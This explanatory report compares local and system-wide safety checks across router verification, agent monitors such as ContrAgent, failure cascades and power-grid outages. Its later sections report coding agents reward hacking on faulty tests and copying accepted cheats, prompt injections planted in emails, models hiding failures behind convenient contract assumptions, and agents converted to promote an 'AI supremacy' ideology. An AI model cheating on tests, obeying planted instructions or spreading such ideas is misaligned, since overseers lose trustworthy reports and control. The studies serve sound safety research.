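The last step, checking whether the passing links reach every router, isn't local. As the ring and the chain showed, no check of fixed radius can decide whether a network is connected. CB-VER searches the whole graph of passing links, which is quick because each link has already been marked as pass or fail. Lightyear instead relies on a path that the operator writes down. An operator could also store a spanning tree of the passing links, so that most changes would need only a local check.

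The same graph shows how many links can fail while a property still holds. In one 13-router network covering three continents, if the single passing link from Seattle to Tokyo failed, the property would no longer be guaranteed for Hong Kong.

Zhang and colleagues proved their method correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. CB-VER verified all four test properties on simulated data-centre networks of up to 2,000 routers within 20 minutes. A whole-network verifier, running on one processor to CB-VER's 16, could not verify one of the properties for 180 routers within 24 hours. The specifications were 22 to 61 lines of code, and the data-centre ones did not get longer as the network grew from 20 routers to 2,000.

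Properties that relate the choices of two arbitrary routers remain hard to prove. For example, no statement about a single router's routes can express the rule that A must use the path ACE exactly when B uses BDE. Zhang and colleagues suggest that expressing such rules may require heavy additions to the model, such as combining copies of the network. CB-VER can also fail to prove some true properties when a network settles in a complicated way.

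### Language models that write router rules

A language model can produce different configurations from the same request, but each finished configuration has definite behaviour, so a verifier can check it without any information about the model. Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-4, now several generations old, in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* The task was to configure a star-shaped network of seven routers so that internet providers could not reach one another through it.

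Given the goal for the whole network and an example packet that violated it, GPT-4 switched back and forth between wrong strategies. It did better with a separate specification for each router and feedback about the faulty rule, though it still needed 12 automated prompts and two from a human. One of the human prompts corrected a filter that dropped only routes carrying all four forbidden tags, when it should have dropped routes carrying any of them.

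Mondal and colleagues did not settle whether a model could add a new policy without interfering with those already verified. With Lightyear's invariants in place, a verifier could at least detect such interference by rerunning the edited router's checks.

Some newer systems use tests instead of local proofs. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes an agent that tries each candidate configuration on a working copy of the whole target network. This catches interactions directly, but only in the situations the trial happens to produce. The checks in *Can You Check That?* (2026) use little compute to test conditions that any correct answer must meet, so a wrong answer can still pass.

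Local proofs also depend on an accurate model of what routers do. In *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026), coding agents added three sets of routing features to a verifier, at a cost of tens of dollars per set. The agents kept working until the verifier's results matched a reference tool's on every test. That is good evidence that the model is accurate, but any error the tests missed in a feature would affect every proof that uses it.

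### Contracts between functions

BMC-Agent, the tool by Sun and colleagues that worked out a contract for the four-byte function, divides the work of checking program code in the same way. Even when a function and its caller both meet the contract, a proof about the caller applies to the real program only if the function's stand-in covers all of the function's effects. This is easier to ensure in routing, because a router's rules describe everything it does to a route, whereas a C function can change memory that its contract doesn't cover.

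Letting a model write the contracts creates a further risk, because the model can hide any failure by assuming it won't happen. Suppose a payment function crashes on negative amounts. If the model adds the assumption that amounts are never negative, the function passes the check, even if another part of the program records refunds as negative payments. BMC-Agent therefore has the solver test whether any known caller can violate a proposed assumption. In an analysis of 600 functions from an operating system written largely by AI, this safeguard rejected 95 proposals over 611 rounds of revision.

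By 23 November 2026, Linux maintainers had merged 14 of the 42 fixes that Sun and colleagues proposed. The tool also found 68 defects in 11 other projects. On the AI-written operating system, 21 of the tool's 43 final reports were real bugs, and the analysis cost an estimated $90. These results show that contracts written by models are useful for finding faults. The contracts are weaker as proofs, because a clean result covers only runs up to a chosen length and only the properties that the tool selected, such as memory safety.

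### A monitor around the agent

When an agent issues a refund or restarts a server, there may be no finished configuration or program to verify first, and a new version of the model may behave differently. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, therefore constrain the agent's tool calls instead of proving anything about the model. Their system, ContrAgent, checks each proposed call against a set of contracts and blocks any call that would break one. For rules of this kind, the agent and ContrAgent together are guaranteed to comply, whichever model the agent uses.

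A contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and guarantee that the agent issues no refund before approval and none above $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves. At each step, a contract has one of three verdicts:

- Fail: the agent has broken the guarantee, or is about to, and no later action could repair it.
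- Idle: the assumption has failed for good, so the contract no longer binds the agent.
- Active: neither has happened, although the agent may still owe an action, such as confirming a refund.

If the session ends and the agent hasn't sent a required confirmation, the verdict changes from active to fail. ContrAgent can remind the agent to send it but can't force it to. A failure to act is harder to rule out than a forbidden act, as with the two services that waited for each other.

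Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on simulated customer service in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The agent had to complete tasks that the written procedure allowed and avoid those it forbade.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
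| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model as the agent, putting the procedure in the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. But the weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks under ContrAgent (68%).

The contracts missed more in recorded sessions from 23 models, where they caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts didn't cover. In a separate test, attackers planted instructions in emails and other tool outputs, and the contracts cut their success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved no harmful tool call. Some, for example, only distracted the agent or changed its written reply.

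ContrAgent also doesn't show how to get from local guarantees to a system-wide property. Its contracts describe one agent's calls, and Xiao and colleagues leave combining several agents' contracts to future work. In the shop, a contract could limit the agent to one restart of payment an hour. Proving that every paid order leaves in a van would also require contracts for payment, orders, the warehouse and delivery, and these would have to state that delivery reads the list at noon.

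### Guarantees that hold with some probability

A monitor can't always decide from a tool call whether a plan matches what the user meant. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts that hold with a stated probability for requirements like this. The first of its three layers compares the plan with the user's intentions and the applicable rules. The second checks that the agent is operating in conditions its designers certified it for, and the third controls the agent's movements or other actions as they happen. Each layer's guarantee provides the assumption the next layer needs.

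They illustrate the design with a care robot that has to visit three rooms. The first layer approves the plan, the second removes a room that is closed for a clinical procedure, and the third stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. They argue that no single layer could do all this, because the necessary information becomes available at different times.

If the layers' guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

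P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If each of the three layers has a 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that all three succeed is at least 85%, whether or not their failures are independent. If the layers always failed together, it would be 95%. A more exact calculation multiplies the first layer's probability of success by the second's, given that the first succeeded, and then by the third's, given that both did.

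Unlike Lightyear's guarantees, guarantees of this kind weaken as more of them are combined. If n guarantees each hold with probability p, the probability that they all hold is at least 1 − n(1 − p). If each of 500 actions is safe with probability 99.9%, this lower bound for the whole run is 50%. If each of the 30,000 checks in the 100-router network held with probability 99.99%, the bound would be negative and therefore uninformative.

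The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, so the steps aren't independent samples, and the estimates must be redone whenever the model changes. Bensalem and colleagues regard both problems as open. Their design covers only single agents, and they give illustrative numbers rather than experimental results.

### Failed assumptions and missing contracts

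Lightyear's proof that unwanted routes never arrive makes unusually few assumptions about the world. Agents' contracts usually have to assume more, for example that an authorisation is genuine or that a room is open. ContrAgent's counts of tool calls are correct only if the surrounding software reports every call. The monitor can withhold a tool's result from the agent if the result violates an assumption, but that doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

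When an assumption fails, Bensalem and colleagues would prefer the guarantee to weaken in proportion to the size of the failure instead of lapsing completely. That requires a way to measure, for example, how much two plans differ in meaning, and they know of none that would work for language models.

Writing the contracts is easier in routing because many routers have the same role and can share an invariant. For ContrAgent, a language model drafts the contracts from policy documents and people review them before use. If an operator's invariants are too weak to support the end-to-end property, one of Lightyear's checks fails, which alerts the operator. ContrAgent gives no such warning when a contract is missing, so if nobody writes one against refunding the same order twice, the second refund goes through.

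## How far from an action can harm spread step by step?

Without contracts, a local check has to rely on harm fading with distance, and the radius it needs depends on how quickly the harm fades. The simplest case to analyse is harm that passes only between neighbours, as when a slow payment service delays checkout, which then delays the storefront.

### A limit on distant effects

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, prove a limit on how much distant components of a network can affect one another. The components learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with numerical rewards. The examples are traffic signals, wireless users who share access points, and an epidemic in which each node chooses how strongly to protect itself.

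Time passes in steps. A component's next state depends on its own state and action and on its neighbours' current states. Each component follows a local policy, choosing its action based only on its own state. At each step it earns a reward between 0 and r̄. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. Qᵢ(z) is component i's expected total discounted reward if the whole network starts in situation z.

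Now take two starting situations, z and z′, that agree on everything within d links of i and may differ in any way farther out. The network has the exponential decay property if, for some constants c and ρ < 1, every such pair satisfies

|Qᵢ(z) − Qᵢ(z′)| ≤ c · ρ^(d+1).

(Qu and colleagues write κ for the radius d.) The same expression limits the error from estimating Qᵢ while ignoring everything beyond d links.

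With local policies and discounted rewards, the property always holds, with ρ = γ and c = r̄/(1 − γ). The reason is that influence moves at most one link per step. A difference more than d links away can't reach i before step d + 1, so until then i's expected rewards are the same in both situations. After that, the worst possibility is that i earns r̄ at every step in one situation and nothing in the other:

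r̄γ^(d+1) + r̄γ^(d+2) + … = r̄γ^(d+1)/(1 − γ).

Suppose rewards go up to 1 and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. At γ = 0.9, the radius d must satisfy 10 × 0.9^(d+1) ≤ 0.1, so it must be at least 43 links. At γ = 0.99, it must be at least 687. Few systems are that deep. For example, if three services rely on each service, a million services fit within 13 links of the first one, so a radius of 43 would include all of them.

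At the radii that safeguards use, the limit is too loose to help. Delivery is three links from payment, so d = 2 is the largest radius around delivery that leaves payment out. At γ = 0.9, the limit still allows a change at payment to reduce delivery's earnings by up to 73% of the most it could ever earn.

The limit shrinks with distance only because more distant harm arrives later and is discounted more. The limit holds even in the epidemic example, where an infection may eventually reach every node. If a step lasts one second, γ = 0.9 means that a loss a minute from now counts for less than 0.2% of the same loss now, which few shop owners would accept. If a loss tomorrow instead counts 99% as much as a loss today, still with one-second steps, keeping the error below 1% of the maximum requires a radius of about 40 million links.

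Harm can also fade by itself. Qu and colleagues consider networks in which every component returns to the same long-run pattern of behaviour, whatever state it starts in. If the remaining difference from that pattern is at most μᵗ after t steps, the decay rate improves from γ to γμ. With μ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the radius needed to keep the error to 0.1 falls from 687 links to 5. A queue that drains after a busy period behaves roughly like this, but a deleted database doesn't, because someone has to restore it.

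The proof also depends on the policies being local. Suppose an operations agent watches a dashboard of the whole shop and restarts payment when delivery reports a fault. Influence then crosses three links in one step, and the proof no longer applies. Nor does the proof cover failures that jump to distant components, as they can in power grids.

A large neighbourhood may contain many irrelevant variables. In *Causality Meets Locality*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025) start from the variables that directly affect a component's reward, trace their causes backwards one link per step, and ignore the rest of the neighbourhood. This at most doubles the limit on the error, to 2r̄γ^(d+1)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the radius needed to keep the error within 0.1 rises from 43 to 50, but the estimate may need far fewer variables. For a safeguard, this saving depends on identifying the causes correctly.

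### When late harm counts in full

Operators often care about long-run average performance, which counts late losses as much as early ones. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, show that an action's effect may then not decay exponentially with distance. These networks can encode hard problems such as graph colouring, so no general guarantee of such decay is possible.

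They do find a condition that restores it. Let Cᵢⱼ be the most that changing component j's current state can change the probabilities of component i's next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cᵢᵢ measures the influence of i's own state and action. Exponential decay holds with rate ρ if

Cᵢ₁ + Cᵢ₂ + … + Cᵢₙ ≤ ρ < 1 for every component i.

For example, a component with a self-influence of 0.2 and two neighbours with an influence of 0.3 each has a total of 0.8. If no component exceeds that total, keeping the error to 0.1 requires a radius of 17. With a third such neighbour, the total is 1.1 and the guarantee no longer holds.

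The condition is hard to meet. A service that stays up until something breaks it, and then down until someone repairs it, has a self-influence of 1 even before counting its neighbours. Qu and colleagues report that decay usually held in randomly generated examples, but these may not represent real services, which engineers don't connect at random.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, add that a larger neighbourhood doesn't always give a better estimate. A larger one reduces the error from ignoring distant components, but it also makes a fixed-size estimator summarise more variables, which can increase its other errors.

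Their work also shows a problem that no radius solves. Two cooperating agents each choose *a* or *b*. They earn 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. If each chooses *a* less than a third of the time, an agent that chooses *a* slightly more often, while the other doesn't change, lowers their expected reward. Both therefore drift towards *b* and stay there. A check that allows only changes that help on their own would also keep them there, even if it had complete information about the network.

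### Counting failures by generation

Qu and colleagues' limit applies to one component at a time, but a failure can reach many. If three services rely on each service, there are 3ᵏ services at distance k. At γ = 0.9, the limit on each service's loss shrinks by 10% with every link, while the number of services triples. The limit on the combined loss at distance k therefore grows by a factor of 2.7 with every link.

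A simpler model counts the failures themselves. The propagation rate λ is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. If λ stays the same throughout, a first failure causes an average of λ failures in the first generation, λ² in the second and λᵏ in the k-th. When λ is below 1, the expected number of further failures is

λ + λ² + λ³ + … = λ/(1 − λ).

Those beyond generation d add up to λ^(d+1)/(1 − λ). Dividing one by the other gives the share of the expected damage beyond generation d:

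share beyond d = λᵈ.

This share leaves out the first failure. Including it would change the share to λ^(d+1). A failure in generation d can't be more than d links from the start, so a check of radius d covers at least the first d generations.

If 2% of the damage lies beyond three generations (the upper limit from GuardedAct's pilot study), then λ³ = 0.02 and λ is about 0.27. That could mean that three services depend on each service, and each of the three has a 9% chance of failing if the service it depends on fails. Suppose that chance rises to 25% at peak load because there is less spare capacity. Then λ is 0.75, and 42% of the damage lies beyond three generations. The total damage also grows, so the expected number of failures beyond three generations is about 170 times as high. The dependency graph stays the same, so the safeguard could not detect the increased risk from it.

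| λ | Expected further failures | Share beyond three generations | Radius that leaves out at most 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.37 | 2% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12.5% | 6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 42% | 14 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 73% | 38 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 97% | 390 |

An average can also hide rare large cascades. If each failure has three dependants and a 25% chance of spreading to each, λ is 0.75. In that case, 42% of failures cause nothing further, and the rest lead to about five more failures on average. λ is also 0.75 if 99 failures in 100 cause nothing and one, perhaps in a login service, takes down 75 others. Someone who watched 50 incidents in that second system would have a 60% chance of seeing no spread, and might conclude that a radius of zero was enough.

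At λ = 1, every generation has the same expected size. Only the size of the system limits the expected total, so no radius captures a fixed share of the damage. If each failed component has three dependants, each with a one-in-three chance of failing as a result, only about 3% of cascades reach a hundredth generation, but those that do average about 35 failures in that generation alone.

When λ is above 1, a cascade may not stop until it runs out of working components. If each of the three dependants has a 50% chance of failing, λ is 1.5, and about 76% of first failures in a very large system start such a cascade.

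A safeguard can follow the links to their end instead of choosing a radius. When an agent fails validation, the system in *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through others. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. This approach covers every recorded path whatever the value of λ, but it can block far more services than would have failed. With three dependants per service and λ = 0.27, it would block 39 services within three links to prevent an average of 0.36 failures.

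### A measured propagation rate

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) measured how λ changes with the number of links between AI agents. Six copies of the model grok-4.3 answered 36 invented two-choice questions. Every agent had a private source that pointed to the right answer, with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%. The experimenters made one agent report the wrong answer to its neighbours, with a stated reliability of 80%. Any agent that accepted the wrong answer passed it on.

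| Links per agent | Neighbours convinced by the first agent | Other agents eventually convinced |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

The last column comes from the 12 questions on which the experimenters let the cascade run to its end. In every layout, a third of the exposed neighbours accepted the wrong answer, so λ rose above 1 only because the first agent had more neighbours to tell. The agents followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, so the experiment tests the arithmetic rather than how gullible agents are.

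The cascades stopped after reaching a third of the agents, even when λ started above 1. Only the two agents with private sources below 80% could be convinced, so the error soon had no other agents to spread to. A rate measured in the first generation can therefore overstate how far harm spreads when most components are resistant.

Niu and colleagues also ran simulations with 32 agents and counted a cascade as large if it reached at least seven of them. In one set of runs, 4.6% of cascades were large when the growth factor (the model's equivalent of λ) was 0.64, and 19.6% were large when it was 1.2. The threshold at 1 is therefore not a sharp boundary in a small network.

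Removing links lowers λ, but it also gives agents fewer chances to correct one another. In an idealised calculation where 32 agents are each right 65% of the time and take a majority vote with their neighbours, each agent needs at least 16 links to reach 90% accuracy. If agents accept false claims readily enough, 16 links already push the growth factor above 1, so no network can reach that accuracy and keep the growth factor below 1. If each agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, adding links doesn't change the growth factor.

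### Failing only when enough neighbours fail

More links raise λ when each failed neighbour adds a separate risk of failure. They can lower it when a component fails only after a certain share of its neighbours has failed. For example, a service with five suppliers of the same data may keep working after losing one, but not after losing three. Duncan Watts analysed cascades of this kind in 2002.

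Suppose a component fails once a fraction φ of its neighbours has failed. If φ is one fifth, a component with at most five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, while a component with more neighbours survives the first failure. Early on, a cascade can therefore spread only through components with few neighbours.

In a large random network, neighbours of the same component are rarely linked to each other, so λ has a simple formula. Let pₖ be the share of components that have k neighbours. A link leads to a component with k neighbours with a probability proportional to k·pₖ. If that component fails, it can pass the failure along its k − 1 other links. So

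λ = Σ k(k − 1)pₖ / Σ k·pₖ,

where the upper sum includes only components with at most 1/φ neighbours and the lower sum includes all of them. With φ at one fifth and links placed at random, the results are:

| Average number of neighbours | λ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

A small seed can reach most of the network when λ is above 1, which here means an average of between about 1 and 5.8 neighbours. With fewer links, the network is in disconnected pieces, and the cascade can't leave the piece where it starts. With more, most components have enough support to survive one neighbour's failure. Within that range, failures first spread through the weakly supported components. The sturdier ones then fail too, as they lose a second and a third neighbour.

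Watts found that in networks just below the upper limit, cascades are rare but reach nearly the whole network. Such a network can absorb many small failures and look very stable before one spreads everywhere, so a good record of past repairs is weak evidence that checking only a small radius is safe.

The spread also depends on where the failures are. In a network of 256 components on a triangular grid that wraps round at the edges, each component has six neighbours. If a component fails once two of its neighbours have failed, a single failure causes no others. Two adjacent failures bring down all 256, because adjacent components share neighbours and each new failure leaves another component with two failed neighbours. If the same number of links were placed at random, the two failed components would usually share no neighbours, and the cascade would stop at once.

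Predicting whether checkout will fail requires knowing the state of all its neighbours, some of which are two links from the action. Predicting each further generation of failures requires looking one link further. However, a radius of 1 is enough if every component stores how many more failed neighbours it can tolerate. An action that takes down one component is then safe if each of that component's neighbours can tolerate at least one more failure, because the failure can't spread to any of them.

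### Cheating among coding agents

AI agents can pass on bad behaviour as well as failures. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. The experiments included 20,111 agents, mostly copies of gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit the tests and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified.

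Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether each submission had been accepted. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
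| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the increase came with the first cheat, so these agents resemble components that can fail when a single neighbour fails. The model also matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The high starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna came largely from one sentence telling agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

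Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, some arranged as triangular grids and others with random links. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

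Most of the early cheating must have started somewhere other than the planted cheat, so these figures don't show one cheat spreading to 30% of a network. Each network had 191 agents, not counting the planted ones, and at most six of the 191 (3%) could see the planted cheat in the first round after it appeared, yet 11% cheated in that round. Seeing honest teammates fail may have been a cause. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none cheated when the record was empty.

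The growth from 11% to 30% is a factor of about 1.4 per round. This factor would equal λ if every new cheat came from a neighbour, but some probably didn't. On a second problem, nobody cheated in 3,055 submissions, so a propagation rate measured on one task may be useless for another.

Cheating reached 34% of agents in the random networks and 26% in the grids, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference. If agents had needed two cheating neighbours to start cheating, it should have spread further in the grids, because adjacent agents there have neighbours in common.

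The results also show how a local check can help harm spread. The faulty test labelled the cheat as approved, which encouraged other agents to copy it. Correct verdicts only partly fixed this. An AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A safeguard that blocks an action can still leave the attempt where other agents will read it. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the copying.

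Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When an unlabelled record showed one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. Once the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Past exposure also increased cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Agents whose first record had been empty cheated on 32%. When a fresh agent took over with only the notes of an agent that had seen the cheat, it cheated on 39%. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the effect, at least on these tasks.

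### False claims and ideologies in agent teams

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked single false claims, such as a wrong software requirement, through teams of language-model agents. They counted an agent as having adopted a claim if its output stated the claim or depended on it. Their model has two rates. In each round, a message from an agent that holds the claim persuades a recipient with probability β, and an agent that holds it drops it with probability δ. A small error initially grows if

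β · s > δ,

where s is the spectral radius, a measure of how strongly the network's links amplify what passes along them. If every agent has k neighbours, s is k. In a network with one hub and 100 agents linked only to it, s is 10 even though the average agent has about two neighbours. An average count of links can therefore badly underestimate spread through a hub.

The agents almost never dropped a false claim. Xie and colleagues estimate β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025 in decentralised teams. A single two-way link gives s = 1, far above the 0.07 needed for growth. In their fitted models, 82% to 100% of agents end up holding the claim, depending on the layout. Exponential decay without discounting isn't guaranteed here either, because an agent that keeps a claim with probability 0.975 has a self-influence close to 1, and one persuasive neighbour takes the total above 1. Xie and colleagues also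 built a layer that traces where each claim came from and intervenes in the messages. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

An error can also get worse as agents pass it on, which a count of failures doesn't capture. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) scored how much 21 types of agent distorted news in 10 subject areas. For one crime story, 16 of the 21 types reached the most severe level, labelled propaganda. In politics and education stories, some agents neutralised the distortion while others greatly increased it.

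Ideas that don't help agents with their task seem to spread less easily. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six coding agents a prompt that made it hold and promote an ideology, such as whale welfare or the supremacy of AI over humans. That agent could influence the other five only through direct messages. The experimenters counted an agent as converted if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology by the end.

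In some runs, whole teams abandoned their coding work, and one group of agents started a project to preserve whale sounds. Harmful ideologies generally spread less than benign ones. The supremacy prompt converted copies of Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but no copies of GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to each agent's instructions stopped almost all conversions.

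Distance also limited the spread in a layout where the first agent could message only one other agent, which could then message the rest. The ideology usually failed to get past that second agent, though it did in some trials. A radius of 1 would have covered most of the damage in these teams, but that may be partly because Papadopoulos and colleagues bred the prompts over many generations to succeed in teams where the first agent could message everyone. Prompts bred to cross two links might spread farther.

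## Why can a failure in a power grid appear far from its cause?

In a power grid, a line can fail while every line between it and the first failure keeps working. A check that finds no failure next to the action therefore doesn't rule out failures farther away, though it would if harm passed only between neighbours.

*Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) maps the blackout of 2 July 1996 in the western United States, in which failures jumped hundreds of kilometres at several points. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (Soltan, Mazauric and Zussman, 2014) shows similar jumps in the Indian blackout of July 2012.

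### How power divides over every path

A router sends a packet along one path, but electricity flows along every available path at once. The share that each path carries depends on the reactance of its lines, which is their opposition to alternating current. Engineers usually estimate the flows with a simplified model that has two rules:

- The flows out of node u add up to p(u), the power that u supplies. If u uses power, p(u) is negative.
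- The flow from u to v is f(u,v) = (θ(u) − θ(v)) / x(u,v).

Here x(u,v) is the line's reactance and θ(u) is the phase angle at u, which describes the timing of the alternating voltage there. The second rule means that reactance times flow adds up to the same total along every route between two nodes. A route with nine times the reactance of another therefore carries one ninth as much power.

Suppose ten identical lines join ten nodes in a ring, and one node sends one unit of power to the node next to it. The direct route has one line and the other route has nine, so the direct line carries 0.9 units and each of the other nine carries 0.1. If the direct line trips (disconnects), each of the other nine has to carry the whole unit.

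Engineers describe such shifts with the line outage distribution factor. If line k trips, the factor for another line l is

(f′(l) − f(l)) / f(k),

where f is a flow before the outage and f′ a flow after it. In the ring, the factor is (1.0 − 0.1)/0.9 = 1 for every remaining line, so the line on the far side gains exactly as much as the line next to the failure. The factor would also be 1 for every line in a ring of 1,000.

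Now suppose an agent proposes to take the direct line out of service. A check of radius 2 examines two more lines on each side. Each would carry 1.0, which is below its rating of 1.2, the most it can carry without tripping, so the check passes. But one line on the far side has a rating of only 0.8, so it trips and no route is left. The check had an accurate map and calculated the nearby flows correctly, but it didn't include the line that tripped. A radius of 5 would always be enough in this ring, but a ring of 1,000 lines could need a radius of 500.

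A ring is an extreme case. If a separate line joined every pair of the ten nodes, losing one would send an eighth of its flow over each of eight two-line detours, and the other 28 lines would carry no more than before. Real grids can be closer to the ring than to this fully connected network. Suppose one unit of flow passes between the two ends of a line. In a grid with n nodes and m identical lines, the line itself carries (n − 1)/m of that unit on average, which follows from a formula proved by Soltan and colleagues. The average is 0.9 for the ring and 0.80 for their model of the western North American grid, which has 1,374 nodes and 1,708 lines.

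The factors depend only on the grid's layout and reactances, not on who is using power at the time. In simulations on the western grid and three kinds of artificial network, Soltan and colleagues found that the factors shrink on average as distance grows. But a small share of a large flow can still be a big change for a line that was carrying little. On the western grid, the flow on one line 11 steps from the outage changed by about ten times its previous value. That isn't dangerous in itself, since a lightly used line may have plenty of spare capacity. Checking whether the line will trip requires its rating and present flow, neither of which is visible from near the outage.

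### What determines how far away the next overload is

Witthaut and Timme (2018), in *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures*, looked for network features that make overloads occur nearer to the first failure or farther from it. In their model, every node sends one unit to every other node along the shortest path. They removed one line from a map of the British high-voltage grid, with each line able to carry 1.5 times its original load. Three other lines became overloaded at once, at distances of 3, 5 and 7 from the removed line, where adjoining lines are at distance 1.

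Three features had the most effect:

- **Triangles.** If the failed line is one side of a triangle, the other two sides form a short detour and take most of its flow. The nearest overload is then almost always in the triangle. Without one, overloads are most common at distances 2 and 3.
- **Path length.** The average distance to an overload grows almost in proportion to the average number of steps between two nodes.
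- **Spare capacity.** With a large α, only a big change in flow can overload a line, and big changes mostly happen close to the failure. With a small α, moderate changes are enough, and these also occur far away.

The third feature is a problem for any fixed radius. As demand rises, spare capacity falls and overloads can occur farther away, even though the map of the grid stays the same. Checks based on a dependency graph have the same weakness when the propagation rate rises at peak load.

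These results come from a model in which everything takes the shortest path, so they are more reliable about the direction of each effect than about distances in a real grid. Soltan and colleagues used the electrical equations and proved that there is no general limit on the distance between successive failures. In each round, their model calculates all flows, disconnects every line carrying more than its rating, and matches supply to demand within each remaining piece. For any distance and any number of rounds, they can design a grid in which one outage starts a cascade that lasts at least that many rounds, with each new failure at least that far from the previous one.

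Soltan and colleagues also designed grids in which an arbitrarily small cut in one line's rating turns a harmless outage into the loss of every line. On a smaller scale, the far line in the ring survives with a rating of 1.0 but trips at 0.99 and cuts off the supply. The designed grids are worst cases, so they don't show how often real grids behave this way. But they do mean that no one can derive a safe radius from the electrical equations alone.

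### When losing two lines does less damage than losing one

Soltan and colleagues prove that a large failure can do less damage than a smaller failure it includes. In some grids, losing one line cuts off all demand, but losing that line together with others leaves all demand supplied.

Suppose a power station at A sends one unit of power to a town at D, mostly over a direct line. The rest goes through B and C over five smaller lines, each rated at 0.55.

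| Line | Reactance | Flow if the direct line fails | Flow if B–C fails as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| A–C | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B–C | 1 | 0.2 | none |
| B–D | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C–D | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If only the direct line fails, A–B and C–D exceed their ratings and trip. The whole unit of power then has to flow from A through C and B to D, which overloads the remaining lines and cuts off the town's supply. If B–C fails at the same time as the direct line, the power splits evenly between two separate routes and nothing else trips. B–C does harm because it lets extra power reach D through the two lines that are already busiest.

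Witthaut and Timme suggest using this effect to stop cascades. In one simulation of the British grid, switching off a second line two steps from the first failure prevented the cascade completely. In their artificial networks, switching off the best second line more than halved the number of disconnected nodes when spare capacity was moderate. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can make traffic worse for everyone.

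A safeguard therefore can't treat approval of a large change as approval of only part of it. In the example, an agent could safely remove the direct line and B–C together, but removing the direct line first would black out the town before the agent could remove B–C. A safeguard also can't assume that the smallest repair is the safest.

### A map of which outages lead to which

If the wiring is a poor guide to where failures go, a different map might be better. Hines and colleagues build one from simulations and call it an influence graph. Its points are the grid's lines and transformers, and an arrow from i to j means that j sometimes fails soon after i. They construct it in four steps:

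1. Simulate many cascades and sort the outages in each one into generations. Outages at least 30 seconds apart count as separate generations.
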